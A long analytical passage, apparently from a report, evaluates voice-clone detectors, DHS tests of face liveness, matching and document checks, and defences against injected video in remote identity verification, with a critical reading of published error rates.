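Hong and colleagues also built a detector on top of a speech model already trained on 436,000 hours of multilingual recordings. They trained the detector on real and fake speech from 30 of the speakers and tested it on ten others. Its EER on fakes from the same three tools was 0.83%, compared with 12.43% for an older statistical method.

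The detector's EER rose to 24.84% on fakes from eight text-to-speech systems that were new to it. The test had 326 clips, 157 real and 169 fake, so the detector got about 39 real clips and 42 fakes wrong. With so few clips, the true error rate on fakes could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 32%. Even 19% is more than 20 times the error rate on familiar systems.

Hong and colleagues conclude that the detector had mostly memorized the traces of the tools it trained on. They may be right, but the test doesn't isolate the generator as the cause. Most of the fakes came from systems that are closed or exist only as demonstrations, and developers choose demonstration clips to impress. The recording conditions presumably changed as well. The same detector had EERs of only 3.48% and 4.59% on two English test sets from 2021, although it had trained on neither their language nor their generators, so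 the eight newer systems must have been hard for some reason besides unfamiliarity. Many of the failures that Hong and colleagues examined by hand involved speech with natural rhythm and breathing.

Background noise raised the detector's equal error rate (EER) from 0.83% to 16.24%. Hong and colleagues lowered it to 2.55% by retraining the detector on artificially distorted speech. Developers can fix this sort of weakness in advance because they know what noise sounds like, but they can't train on the output of a generator that nobody has released yet.

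They also report that compressing the audio made almost no difference, but this result doesn't support their suggestion that the detector would work for phone banking. Their compressed files used 100 kilobits per second or more, while common narrowband formats for mobile and internet calls use roughly 4 to 25.

The table gives a rough estimate of the share of clones that would get past a bank using both a matcher and a detector. It multiplies the share of clones the matcher accepted by the share of fakes the detector missed at its equal-error threshold.

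| Cloning tool | Average score | Past the matcher | Past both, familiar generator | Past both, unfamiliar generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-speech A | 0.598 | 56.2% | 0.5% | 14% |
| Text-to-speech B | 0.679 | 82.7% | 0.7% | 21% |
| Voice conversion | 0.558 | 43.1% | 0.4% | 11% |

NIST recommends that no more than 7% of attacks get through a whole biometric system. This imaginary bank stays well under that limit against familiar tools, but exceeds it against all three tools if they behave like the unfamiliar ones. In the last column, where the EER is about 25%, the bank would also reject about one genuine caller in four. The multiplication assumes that the two checks fail independently. If clones that fool the matcher also tend to fool the detector, more attacks get through than these figures show.

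### What the ASVspoof challenges found

Far more data comes from the ASVspoof challenges, public competitions in detecting fake speech that academic and industry researchers have run since 2015. They always test entrants on generators missing from the official training data. The fifth edition, in 2024, used speech from almost 2,000 volunteers who had recorded themselves at home, and 16 kinds of attack. Outside contributors made the fakes and could tune them against stand-in matchers and detectors. Seven of the 16 attacks included audio altered to defeat a particular kind of model, a form of adaptive attack discussed later.

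In the first results reported in *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024), two standard detectors that had done well in earlier years had equal error rates (EERs) of 29.12% and 36.04%. The same two designs had EERs of 1.37% and 2.14% in Hong and colleagues' test on familiar tools. The lowest EER was 8.61% among entrants who could use only the official training data and 2.59% among those who could start from large pretrained speech models.

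A second track tested matcher and detector together. The organisers used a weighted error score like the one in the first section, where lower is better and letting every caller in scores 1. Their own matcher, which had the same design as the one Hong and colleagues used and also learned from VoxCeleb, scored 0.69 without a detector, even at its best possible threshold. Adding one of the standard detectors barely helped, lowering the score to 0.68. The best entry scored 0.08, so a good detector removes most of the damage that clones do to a matcher.

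The error rates above assume that someone picks the ideal threshold after seeing the answers, but a bank has to choose one in advance. When Wang and colleagues applied a threshold fixed beforehand, the best detector in the competition accepted every fake, because its scores were on a different scale from the one the threshold assumed. Several of the other leading teams made the same mistake. A simple conversion largely repairs it, but on a live phone line it would have been disastrous.

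In a longer paper on the same challenge, Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026) tested how well detectors from the challenge worked on other data. Four of the five best teams ran their detectors, unchanged, on five other collections of real and fake speech. Their EERs were between 3.3% and 4.3% on a sample from the original challenge, but between 10% and 27% on the other collections, with one exception at 6.85%. Some of those collections were years older than the challenge, and one dated from 2015, so detectors can evidently fail on old fakes as well as new ones if the old ones leave different traces. *Joint Optimization of ASV and CM tasks* (2026), an entry to a newer competition called WildSpoof, reports the same kind of drop on the final hidden test set.

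Averages over many generators also hide the ones that are hardest to detect. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) describes a combined matcher and detector with a detection EER of 3.60% on the challenge data. For individual generators, the EER ranged from 0.48% to 7.74%. The highest was for a freely downloadable voice cloner from 2022, which had also been the hardest to detect for challenge entrants that used pretrained models.

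### The newest commercial detectors

Vendors can fairly say that their products are now well ahead of the research systems. *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the researchers' own company's detector on more than five million clips from ten public benchmarks. On the ASVspoof 5 data, its equal error rate (EER) was 0.14%, less than a tenth of the best challenge result two years earlier. The paper also cites an academic leaderboard on which four competing products had EERs between 0.38% and 0.79% on data from the same challenge. Narrowband telephone formats barely affected the company's detector, which had EERs of 0.10% to 0.29% on them.

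Neural Defend sells the product and ran the test itself, although it used complete public test sets that others can check. It is harder to tell whether the model had already trained on the challenge clips, which are public, because outsiders can't see a proprietary model's training data. Selvarajan and colleagues say they did not tune the model for any particular benchmark, but its original training data could still overlap with the test sets.

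The vendor's less favorable results deserve more weight, since it has no reason to exaggerate them. On fakes that had circulated on social media, the detector had an EER of 11.05% and caught 79% of them, including 97% of those in Spanish but only 57% of those in Portuguese. Replay caused a bigger problem. The detector caught 99.84% of clones when it received the original file, but only 57.62% after someone had played the clone through a loudspeaker and recorded it again. This is a realistic case, since Wenger and colleagues' volunteers played their clones to WeChat and Alexa through loudspeakers.

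Outside tests of commercial detectors have given worse results than the leaderboard. Selvarajan and colleagues cite a study of fake audio that circulated in 2024, in which the best of eight commercial detectors was right 89% of the time.

Compression could become a bigger problem than it is now. Neural codecs use a neural network to compress speech into very little data and rebuild it at the other end. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that seven research detectors all got much worse on audio that had passed through such codecs. One detector's EER rose from 1.01% to an average of 51.2%, which is no better than chance. The likely cause, according to Wang and colleagues in their 2026 paper, is that neural codecs leave marks on genuine speech that resemble those of a speech generator. If phone networks and calling apps adopt these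 codecs widely, detectors that look for such marks will start to flag honest callers. Neural Defend's detector had an EER of only 0.28% on the one neural codec in the ASVspoof 5 data, so the problem may be fixable for codecs that developers can train on.

### Looking beyond the voice

Even an excellent detector produces many false alarms when clones are rare. Suppose a bank takes a million calls a month and 100 of them are clones. A detector that wrongly flags 0.16% of genuine callers, as Neural Defend's did on the ASVspoof 5 data, would flag about 1,600 customers along with the 100 clones. The bank can't hang up on all of them, so it needs another way to check the callers it flags.

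Many vendors therefore use more than the sound. Selvarajan and colleagues describe a detector's score as one signal among several, which may include a person's judgement and metadata about the call, such as the calling number, the route through the network and the kind of line or device. A cloned voice doesn't change this metadata, so a check on it doesn't need retraining whenever a new generator comes out. Some vendors also keep checking throughout the call. *Deepfakes, social engineering push identity checks into live conversations* (McConvey, 2026) reports that Pindrop, a call-security company, and two others have added continuous fraud detection. *Deepfakes are overwhelming businesses unprepared to deal with AI threat* (McConvey, 2026) relays Pindrop's figure that 93% of business leaders fear they are unprepared, though Pindrop has a commercial interest in alarm. In Il Sole 24 Ore's *Voice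 cloning e banche* (October 2026), Italian banks explain how they try to contain the risk from cloned voices.

Metadata is a sensible addition, but it protects the account without improving the speaker check. If the attacker has the customer's phone, the call looks normal and the voice check is again the only obstacle. Metadata also makes the banks' own evidence hard to interpret. Lloyds' report of no synthetic-voice fraud could mean that the voice check stops clones, that other checks stop the callers who use them, that few criminals have tried, or that some clones got through unnoticed.

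### A test that would settle it

To separate these explanations, an independent laboratory would have to test real bank phone lines, at the banks' own thresholds, with a few hundred consenting customers. Each customer would call several times in their own voice over some weeks, from quiet rooms and noisy streets. These calls would measure how often the system accepts genuine customers, a rate Hong and colleagues left out.

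The laboratory would then call the bank as each customer, using clones from several generators, including at least two released after the bank last updated its system. Some clones should be made from half a minute of speech, which is closer to what a thief could get from a private person, and some from 20 minutes. The laboratory would feed some clones directly into the phone line and play others through a loudspeaker. It would make half of the clone calls from an unfamiliar phone and half from the customer's own phone, so that the metadata looks normal in the second half. Comparing the two halves would show how much of the protection comes from the voice rather than the metadata.

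The results need to be counted by customer and by generator. Azure's acceptances in 2021 clustered on particular voices, so ten clips of one person give much less information than one clip each of ten people. Three hundred customers would be enough, because if none of a generator's clones got through, its true success rate would very probably be below about 1%. Repeating the test with the same generators a month or two later would show how fast the vendor catches up.

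If clones from the new generators pass less than 7% of the time from the customer's own phone, while at least 95% of genuine calls pass, ValidSoft is right about that product, at least for attackers who don't adapt to it. If 20% or more of the clones pass, as the rough calculation from Hong and colleagues' numbers suggests they might, OpenAI is right, and the bank is relying on its other checks. Wenger and colleagues showed on a small scale that volunteers can safely test their own accounts. With a bank's cooperation, the laboratory could also see the scores and thresholds behind each decision.

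## Do face checks catch a fake shown to the camera?

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has twice tested commercial face checks. It invited vendors to submit products to the Maryland Test Facility, where volunteers used them on ordinary smartphones and testers attacked them with fakes. Nobody has published a similar independent test of commercial voice checks on live bank lines.

### Passive and active checks

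Passive PAD checks the image or video alone for signs of a fake, such as the glare of a screen, the edge of a sheet of paper or an odd skin texture. Active PAD gives a prompt and judges whether a live person could have produced the response. A printed photo can't respond, but the prompts take time, and some honest people don't follow them properly.

DHS tests passive systems on images it collected beforehand, while volunteers use the active ones in person, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation*. If a volunteer misreads an instruction, that therefore counts against the active system. In the 2024 round, DHS tested the passive systems only on well-lit photos that staff had helped the volunteers take, so their rejection rates look better than they would with photos people took at home.

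The "active" label can also mislead. Identy.io, an American vendor, entered its product as active, but its press release, *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026), describes a check that requires no gestures. The product's results are therefore not evidence that asking people to turn their heads works.

Testers sort the fakes by the effort they take. Paravision (2026), a face-recognition vendor that took part in the testing, lists printed photos and screen replays as class A, masks and cut-out photos as class B, and fakes that need specialised hardware or more money as class C.

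### The 2024 demonstration

DHS's first round was the Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration (RIVTD). In its liveness track, testers tried six active and 15 passive systems with about 660 volunteers and more than 1,200 attacks, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*. DHS wanted each system to reject fewer than 3% of genuine users and accept fewer than 3% of fakes.

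Two active and two passive systems stopped every attack. The median error rate on printed photos and screen replays was 2%, but one system missed 88% of them. Fakes that took more effort got through more often. Testers counted each active system separately on iPhones and Android phones, for 12 combinations. Ten met the limit for class A fakes, but only six did for classes B and C.

None of the six active systems kept its rejection rate for genuine users below the 3% limit. The best rejected 3.5% and the worst 58.6%. Error rates were 9% for people aged 18 to 45 and 20% for older people. Nine of the 15 passive systems met the limit, though it helped that staff supervised their photos.

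### The liveness track of the 2025 rally

DHS ran a second round in 2025, the Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR), and set a basic limit and a stricter goal for each measure. Its liveness track tested six active and 12 passive systems on 645 volunteers, using an iPhone 14, a Samsung Galaxy S22 and a Google Pixel 7. DHS published the results under aliases, and some vendors then revealed which alias was theirs.

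Eight of the 12 passive systems met the limit on rejecting genuine users, but only one, Paravision's, met the limit on accepting fakes, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. The table gives the results of four vendors that identified themselves.

| Vendor | Kind | Fakes accepted (APCER) | Genuine users rejected (BPCER) | Met every limit |
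|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paravision | passive | 1.7% | about 0.5% | yes |
| Incode | passive | about 14% | under 5% | no |
| Identy.io | active | 0% | 6% | no |
| Idemia Public Security | active | 3.3% | 4.8% | yes |

The figure for Incode is an estimate based on claims from two vendors. Paravision says the next-best passive system had eight times Paravision's APCER, and Incode, another identity-verification vendor, says it came second.

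Incode also explains that the published APCER is the rate for the worst type of fake within the worst class, and advises buyers to look beyond it to the results for every type. That is sensible, but the worst case is still the right main figure, because attackers keep using a weak spot once they find it.

A face check can stop the most elaborate fakes and still accept simpler ones. Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR’s biometric PAD track* reports that a passive system from Aware, a Massachusetts biometrics company, blocked every class C attack but still accepted more fakes than the limit allowed. The fakes it accepted must have been of simpler kinds.

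Identy.io's active system was the only one of the 18 to stop every attack, but it exceeded the 5% limit on rejected genuine users by a percentage point. The company says the excess came from iPhones, since the system rejected only 3.4% of genuine users on Android. A bank that cares mostly about fraud could reasonably prefer it to the two systems that met every limit. But the test included a limited number of attacks, so the true share that would get through may be somewhat higher than 0%.

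Results also change between rounds. Idemia's active system stopped every attack in 2024, but in 2025 it accepted 3.3% of the fakes that worked best against it. The software may have changed, or the testers may have used better fakes.

A laboratory certificate wouldn't have distinguished these products. Paravision and Identy.io both report perfect scores at the second level of tests by iBeta, a laboratory that vendors pay to certify their products. Incode got a perfect score at iBeta's third and hardest level two to three months after RIVR, having retrained its models. A buyer can't tell whether Incode's software improved quickly or iBeta's fakes were easier for it than DHS's worst type.

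### Bad light and unattended selfies

The test of nine commercial passive systems by Howard and colleagues also included unsupervised photos. Their 634 volunteers used the same three phone models as RIVR's. In office light and in near-darkness, a member of staff guided each volunteer and asked for another photo if the first was poor. In the third condition, automatic capture, volunteers followed on-screen instructions in a well-lit room without staff help, and an app took the picture.

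In office light, seven of the nine systems rejected fewer than 3% of genuine users even on the phone where they performed worst. Four did so with automatic capture, and one did in near-darkness.

All the photos were genuine, so the experiment measures only how many honest people the systems would turn away. It can't show whether the systems also miss more fakes in the dark. These rejections could still weaken security indirectly, because if complaints lead an operator to loosen the PAD threshold, more fakes get through even in good light.

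The drop from seven systems to one makes the effect of darkness look slightly larger than it was. Of the eight systems that failed in near-darkness, four rejected 5% to 7% of users on their worst phone, not far over the limit. Only about half the volunteers took part in the two staff-guided conditions, so the difference between 3% and 5% is roughly six people. The other four systems had rejection rates between 25% and 66%.

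Howard and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all the results to avoid relying on the 3% cut-off. It predicts that a typical system rejects 1.4% of genuine users in office light, 2.8% with automatic capture and 5.4% in near-darkness.

The phone model mattered nearly as much as the vendor. In the dark, one system rejected 66% of genuine users on the iPhone and 4% on the Samsung. Although a bank can choose its vendor, it can't control which phones its customers use, and they own far more models than the three tested.

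### A live person with someone else's document

Liveness checks can't catch a real person who holds up somebody else's identity document. Only the matcher can, by detecting that the selfie and the photo on the document show different people.

RIVR's matching track tested 16 systems on 1,632 volunteers, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that ten systems met every basic limit and five met every goal, but three wrongly rejected more than half of genuine users. Some had trouble even cropping the face out of the document photo.

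Testers compared volunteers first with random strangers, then with strangers of similar age, sex and race. The median system's false match rate (FMR) was about 11 times higher for the similar strangers. At that ratio, a system that accepts one random stranger in 10,000 would accept about one similar stranger in 900. The 2024 round found a tenfold increase, so this looks like a stable property of face matchers. An FMR measured on random pairs therefore understates the risk from an impostor who chooses the ID of someone of similar age, sex and race.

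Good matchers can still tell most similar people apart. Shufti, one of the five that met every goal for random strangers, reported 50 false matches in 250,000 comparisons of similar people, or 0.02%, twice the goal of 0.01%. Only three systems met the goal for similar people, and Paravision's was the only one that also met all the other goals, according to Paravision's *Only Vendor to Meet All Goals, Including Resistance to Look-Alike Fraud*.

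"Look-alike" in the title is a bit too strong, because people who share an age group, sex and race don't necessarily look alike. Someone who deliberately chose a document with a similar face would probably get through more often than these figures suggest.

### Is the document real?

The third part of a remote identity check decides whether the document is genuine. In 2024 DHS tested 12 such systems on 1,000 real and 1,000 fake state identity cards, but kept the detailed results secret to avoid helping fraudsters. Arun Vemury, who directs DHS's biometric and identity technology center, said that "the error rates were quite large", according to Nextgov's *DOGE allies want more online identity verification despite its mixed efficacy* (2025). One cause is that the security features on a driving licence aren't necessarily meant for online checks, and many are easier to judge with the card in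 hand than from a photo.

The 2025 rally did publish its results. *Inside DHS's RIVR* (Singal, 2026) describes how testers used smartphones to photograph genuine documents from Maryland and California, along with counterfeits. Five of the seven systems accepted too many fakes, and four rejected too many genuine documents. One rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted over 10% of the fakes.

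Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* concluded that none of the seven systems was robust. That is fair for six of them but harsh on the seventh, which stayed within every limit and met two of the three goals. That system was evidently Microblink's. Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* reports that Microblink's system accepted 0.88% of fake documents and rejected 3.15% of genuine ones. The test included licences from only two states, so it doesn't show how the system would do on licences from the others.

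Incode's system wrongly rejected only 0.6% of genuine documents, the lowest rate in the test, but it accepted 13.79% of fakes, far above the limit. The company's blog advertises the 0.6% figure as the "lowest document fraud rate", although it doesn't measure fraud.

### How the three parts combine

A genuine customer has to get through all three parts of the check, so the chances of a wrong rejection add up:

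share of genuine customers accepted = (1 − DFRR) × (1 − FNMR) × (1 − BPCER)

The document false rejection rate (DFRR) is the share of genuine documents that the system rejects. The formula assumes that the three errors are independent. Microblink's document check had a published error rate of 3.15%, and Paravision's matcher and liveness check had published rates of about 0.08% and about 0.5%. A chain of these three would accept about 96% of genuine customers. If each part wrongly rejected 5%, the chain would accept about 86%.

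A fraudster, by contrast, usually has to fool only one of the three parts, because they would pass the other two anyway. For example, a live person with someone else's genuine document passes the liveness and document checks. The table shows which part has to stop each kind of fraud, with two vendors' error rates from RIVR.

| Fraud | Part that has to stop it | Lower error rate | Another vendor's |
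|---|---|---|---|
| Fake of the owner's face, with the owner's real document | liveness check | 1.7% (Paravision) | about 14% (Incode) |
| Live person of similar age, sex and race, with a real document | matcher | below 0.01% (Paravision) | 0.02% (Shufti) |
| Live person, with a forged document showing their own photo | document check | 0.88% (Microblink) | 13.8% (Incode) |

If fraudsters can choose the kind of fraud, the weakest part sets the risk, so the three error rates can't be multiplied together. Taking the lower rate in each row, the highest of the three is 1.7%, for fakes of the face. If the bank kept Paravision's two face checks but used Incode's document check, the highest would be 13.8%, about eight times worse. Testing under the ISO/IEC PAD standard wouldn't reveal this, because overall system-level security is outside its scope.

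After the 2024 round, DHS worked out how 3,024 combinations of a liveness check, a matcher and a document check would perform. SAIC's *A ‘Real’ Look at Evaluating Biometric and Identity Systems for Remote Identity* (2026) reports that the median combination accepted only 46% of genuine users, and that fewer than 1% of combinations met the targets for both security and convenience. Vemury told Nextgov that only 5% of the combinations accepted genuine users at least 90% of the time.

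These figures probably make the market look worse than it is. The combinations include every bad part as often as every good one, which is not how a sensible buyer would choose, and one matcher in the 2024 test did not match any selfie to its document. SAIC is also a contractor whose scientists work on the DHS tests, and it promotes testing as a paid service in its paper.

A separate US government study gives a more realistic picture, because it tested five commercial identity checks on nearly 4,000 volunteers. The median system accepted 85% of genuine users, according to SAIC's summary. Biometric Update's *GSA equity test shows selfie biometrics effective* reports that one system wrongly rejected 53.1% of them, and that only two of the five treated all demographic groups equally well. The median is much better than 46%, but it still means turning away about one honest applicant in seven,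 the harm that EPIC and the ACLU described.

### What a buyer can assume

Some products work well, as the vendors claim. Paravision's passive liveness check and Idemia's active one met every limit in RIVR, Identy.io's check stopped every fake, and five matchers met every goal. Altman's expectation that convincing fakes would soon defeat video checks has not yet come true for fakes held up to a camera, at least against the best systems.

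But a buyer can't assume that an ordinary product is one of these. Eleven of the 12 passive systems in RIVR accepted too many fakes of at least one type. Vendors entered voluntarily, knowing that DHS would measure their systems, so products from vendors that didn't enter may well be worse. The aliases also make products harder to judge, because vendors with good results announce them and the others can stay silent. A buyer can ask any vendor whether it took part and under which alias, as Paravision's *Making Sense of DHS RIVR PAD in a World of iBeta* suggests, and should treat a refusal as a bad sign.

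Using a product won't necessarily show whether it works. Vemury told Nextgov that when an identity check turns someone away, people tend to assume it caught a fraudster, though it may have rejected an honest applicant. Someone who gives up halfway could also be a fraudster or an honest applicant. Even vendors often don't know how well their products work, he said, and rely on customers to tell them how much fraud gets through. Those reports leave out any fake that the customer didn't notice.

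A bank that wants to rely on a face check should therefore pick each of the three parts by its published error rates, then test the whole chain with volunteers on many kinds of phone, in bad light and without staff to help. It also needs to repeat the test when the vendor updates the software. This is a lot of work for a small bank, and more independent tests would make it easier. *Mitek's passive liveness impresses in biometric image benchmark* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that a university research centre now runs its own passive liveness benchmark, in which the vendor Mitek did well. *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing* (Singal, 2026) reports that DHS has set benchmarks for a second rally with tougher data and a deepfake test, and plans to name the vendors in the third. The liveness results so far cover only fakes presented to a camera, not video injected behind it.

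## Can a verifier trust video from a device it does not control?

When an attacker shows a fake face to a phone's camera, the video may contain screen glare, paper edges or mask seams that give the fake away. The best products in the DHS tests caught nearly all such fakes. An injection attack bypasses the camera, so the server receives a stream without these signs.

According to *Biometric data injection attack detection*, the European specification for testing injection, ISO/IEC's general model of a biometric system has nine points of attack. Presentation attacks happen at the first point, the sensor, and injection attacks happen at the second, after capture and before the software extracts features from the sample.

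Good presentation attack detection may push attackers toward video injection. In Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard*, Carta, who has published research on video injection, says that the best liveness checks easily spot a face on a screen, which gives attackers a reason to bypass the stage where those checks work. Injection also scales better. According to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*, experts at the European Association for Biometrics (EAB) say that presentation attacks take manual work each time, whereas someone who has found a way to inject video can repeat it in volume.

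Encrypting the connection doesn't solve the problem, because it only stops outsiders from changing the video on its way to the bank. Here the attacker is the sender, and the forgery enters before the device encrypts anything. *Principles of Designing Robust Remote Face Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2024) makes this point and adds that the attack is easiest on PCs, because they accept virtual cameras. A virtual camera is a program that the operating system treats as a camera but that supplies whatever video the user chooses. Most people install one for a harmless purpose, such as streaming.

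The same paper divides injected content into deepfakes, replayed recordings and video altered to mislead a model. A liveness check may still catch a deepfake, since face swaps leave flaws in the picture. A replayed recording of the real customer has no such flaws and shows a live person in every frame, so a model that judges only the frames should accept it. The bank must either ask for something the recording can't contain or find evidence that the stream came from a camera.

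### Asking for random gestures

A bank can rule out a recording by asking for a gesture it has just chosen, but an attacker using a live face swap can still comply, because the software puts the victim's face on the attacker's own moving head. iProov therefore has a point when it calls instructions such as "turn your head" increasingly obsolete. Gestures might still help by making the swap harder to render, which would give a detector more flaws to find. Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026) tested that idea at Brno University of Technology in *Not All Challenges Are Equal*.

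Six volunteers each recorded six genuine sessions and 12 attack sessions on a website, making 108 sessions in total. In the attacks, one of two public face-swap tools gave the volunteer another person's face, and a virtual camera sent the altered video to the site. One tool needs a model trained for the person it imitates, and the other works from a few photos. The attacks imitated 24 people, matched to the volunteers by sex and ethnic group because mismatched swaps tend to break.

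Each session began with two seconds of sitting still, followed by five to nine gestures in random order. A detector that had never trained on either tool's output scored the frames. Firc and colleagues summarised how well its scores separated attacks from genuine sessions with the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The ROC curve plots the share of attacks caught against the share of genuine sessions wrongly flagged, at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine session:

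AUC = P(s_attack > s_genuine)

The AUC, which is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect separation, was 0.878 for the two seconds of sitting still and 0.988 for the average across the gestures. The 72 attacks and 36 genuine sessions form 2,592 pairs of one attack and one genuine session. The detector misordered about 316 of these pairs when people sat still and about 31 when they moved.

The gestures may not deserve all the credit. The first figure comes from one two-second clip and the second from an average over at least five clips, and averaging several noisy scores improves almost any detector. Firc and colleagues had no comparison in which people sat still for as long as the gestures took. Single kinds of gesture did much less well than whole sessions:

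| Request | AUC, tool with a trained model | AUC, tool working from photos |
|---|---|---|
| Sit still | 0.847 | 0.910 |
| Change expression | 0.871 | 0.924 |
| Turn or lean the head | 0.927 | 0.943 |
| Cover part of the face | 0.882 | 0.840 |
| Two actions at once | 0.932 | 0.867 |

No entry is close to 0.988, so averaging must account for much of the gain. Averaging probably still helps more with varied poses than with a longer still clip, since the frames of a still clip all look alike.

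Covering part of the face made detection worse against the photo-based tool, with an AUC of 0.840 compared with 0.910 for sitting still. This is probably because the tool can leave objects in front of the face out of the swap. A hand then appears unaltered, with clean edges, and hides some of the fake skin where the detector would look for flaws. Firc and colleagues never ran the tool without this ability, so they can't confirm that it caused the drop.

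Chance could also explain this result. It was one of eight such comparisons, each with a 95% confidence interval, and the only one whose interval excluded zero. If no gesture made any difference and the comparisons were independent, at least one of the eight would look significant about a third of the time. I still expect a bank that picks its gestures from studies of older tools to run into this problem eventually, because face-swap developers fix the visible weaknesses in their software.

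Response time might still make that gesture useful. The median time to complete an action was 3.1 seconds in genuine sessions, 4.0 seconds with the model-based tool and 3.6 seconds with the photo-based one. The gap was clearest when people had to cover part of their face, where timing alone gave an AUC of 0.800, compared with 0.732 over a whole session. Some of the delay comes from the face-swap software and the virtual camera, so faster hardware would presumably shrink it. A bank would also have to measure its own customers' normal response times before relying on timing.

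The complete system, which combined the detectors with a time limit on every gesture, had an APCER of 2.8% (two of 72 attacks) and a BPCER of 11.1% (four of 36 genuine sessions). Even if all the sessions were independent, the true APCER could be nearly 10%, and the true BPCER could be anywhere from about 3% to 26%. The researchers had set the thresholds on recordings of one person, which may be why the system rejected so many genuine sessions from other people. They also left out sessions that timed out and didn't record how many there were. Counting those sessions could lower the APCER and raise the BPCER, because a timeout blocks attackers and genuine customers alike.

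Only six volunteers took part, and each one's sessions share a face, a manner of moving and often a room, so the 108 sessions contain much less information than sessions from 108 strangers would. Leaving out any one volunteer kept the AUC between 0.983 and 0.998, so the result did not depend on a single person. But all six came from one broad ethnic group, and four were in their twenties. The experiment therefore can't show how the system would treat the customers a bank most needs to know about, such as an 80-year-old or someone with darker or lighter skin than the volunteers.

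### Looking for a virtual camera

A bank can also examine the camera instead of the face. *Virtual camera detection* (Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Verigram, an identity-verification vendor in Kazakhstan, does this on websites. The web page asks the camera to change its resolution and frame rate several times, then records what the browser reports, what the camera delivers and how long each change takes. A physical camera usually needs time to reconfigure its hardware, while a virtual camera makes the change in software, often faster, and sometimes reports a change that never happened. A machine-learning model turns these measurements into a score.

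The data consisted of 30,000 genuine sessions and 2,812 attacks, far more than in the Brno experiment. The AUC was above 0.9, which sounds good until one picks a threshold:

| Attacks accepted (APCER) | Genuine users rejected (BPCER) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 14.6% |
| 1% | 68.3% |
| 0.1% | 91.7% |

To let in only one attack in 100, the website would have to turn away two out of three genuine users. Even the mildest setting rejects one in seven, although Kurmankhojayev and colleagues write that the model keeps false alarms low. The last row is unreliable because it depends almost entirely on the one or two attacks that looked most like real cameras. The test set was a fifth of the sessions and contained about 562 attacks, and 0.1% of 562 is about half an attack.

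The mix of devices also makes the result harder to interpret. The data had 225 attacks and nine genuine sessions on Linux computers, and 1,066 attacks and 23,069 genuine sessions on Android. If the camera's responses differ by operating system, as Kurmankhojayev and colleagues say they do, the model could have learned partly to recognise Linux, and might reject genuine customers who use it. However, they report that training on a larger dataset noticeably improved the results, so the table may understate how well the vendor's current product works.

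They suggest using the check at a loose setting, with other defences behind it. If a bank put the check in front of the Brno system and the two failed independently, about 0.3% of attacks would get through (10% × 2.8%), but the pair would reject about 24% of genuine customers. The independence is also doubtful, because someone skilled enough to hide a virtual camera is probably good at face swaps too.

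The check assumes that the attacker uses virtual camera software and does not alter the browser's responses. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues accept that someone could forge the responses, but think it would take more expertise and effort than it is worth. That may be true for a small fraud, but a method that works on thousands of accounts would justify a lot of effort. In most of the attack sessions, the camera's name was already missing or disguised, so the model doesn't use it. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues also left out attacks that replace the video without a virtual camera.

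### Checking that somebody is holding the phone

When people take a selfie, they typically raise the phone towards the vertical, hold it fairly still for about a second after the picture, then tilt it back. Injected video lacks this movement unless the attacker supplies it. In *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026), Rantahalvari, Silvén and colleagues from the Finnish company Candour and the University of Oulu tested whether a phone's motion sensors could expose fakes on this basis.

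Thirty people took 375 selfies with a commercial identity-checking app while the phone recorded its own movement. The detectors learned only from genuine selfies, and the researchers tested them on new people and on stand-ins for attacks. The method with the fewest false acceptances overall wrongly rejected 2.4% of genuine selfies and accepted 32% of the fakes. That 32% is an average of three cases that have little in common:

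- It rejected all six sessions in which the phone lay on a table or sat in a mount.
- It accepted two of 11 in which somebody held the phone in front of another screen.
- It accepted 14 of 18 in which the movement was genuine but out of step with the selfie by 1.5 to 3 seconds.

The method detects fakes when the phone is motionless, but only six sessions tested this, so the true acceptance rate could still be as high as 39%. It mostly fails when the movement is real and only the timing is wrong. The tests used stand-ins for injection attacks, not actual injections. Every participant used the same phone model while seated, in one session, and people who are standing on a train or have a tremor may move quite differently.

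The movement data could also help to recognise the user, but less than the best equal error rate, 1.07%, suggests. The classifier that achieved it had trained on all 30 people, and it wrongly accepted 7% of other users when its threshold was fixed in advance. Detectors trained on only ten selfies from the account holder were much weaker. The two that almost never rejected the account holder accepted 75% and 80% of other users.

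This method assumes that the attacker has no real phone in hand or can't combine its movement with the forged video. Rantahalvari and colleagues say it fails against a compromised phone, where software replaces the camera feed while the attacker moves the phone as any customer would. They also cite earlier research that fed false motion data to Android apps without taking over the whole phone, although Android has since restricted some of the ways to do this. They would count a low motion score as evidence for rejecting the user or asking for more proof, but would never let a high score override a rejection by the face matcher.

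### Signed evidence from the device

A bank can use attestation instead of guessing about the camera. Protected hardware in the phone cryptographically signs a statement that the operating system is unmodified, or that the request comes from the genuine app, and the bank's server checks the signature. In a stricter version, the camera itself would sign its images. Apple's Face ID does something like this inside the phone, but apps never receive the images, so a bank can't use them for its own remote check.

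A signature on the app and operating system makes it harder to use a modified phone, but the server still has to trust everything between the camera and the app. A signature from the camera protects that path. Neither signature helps against a fake shown to the camera, because a genuine camera will also sign a picture of a screen. PAD is therefore still necessary even if attestation works perfectly.

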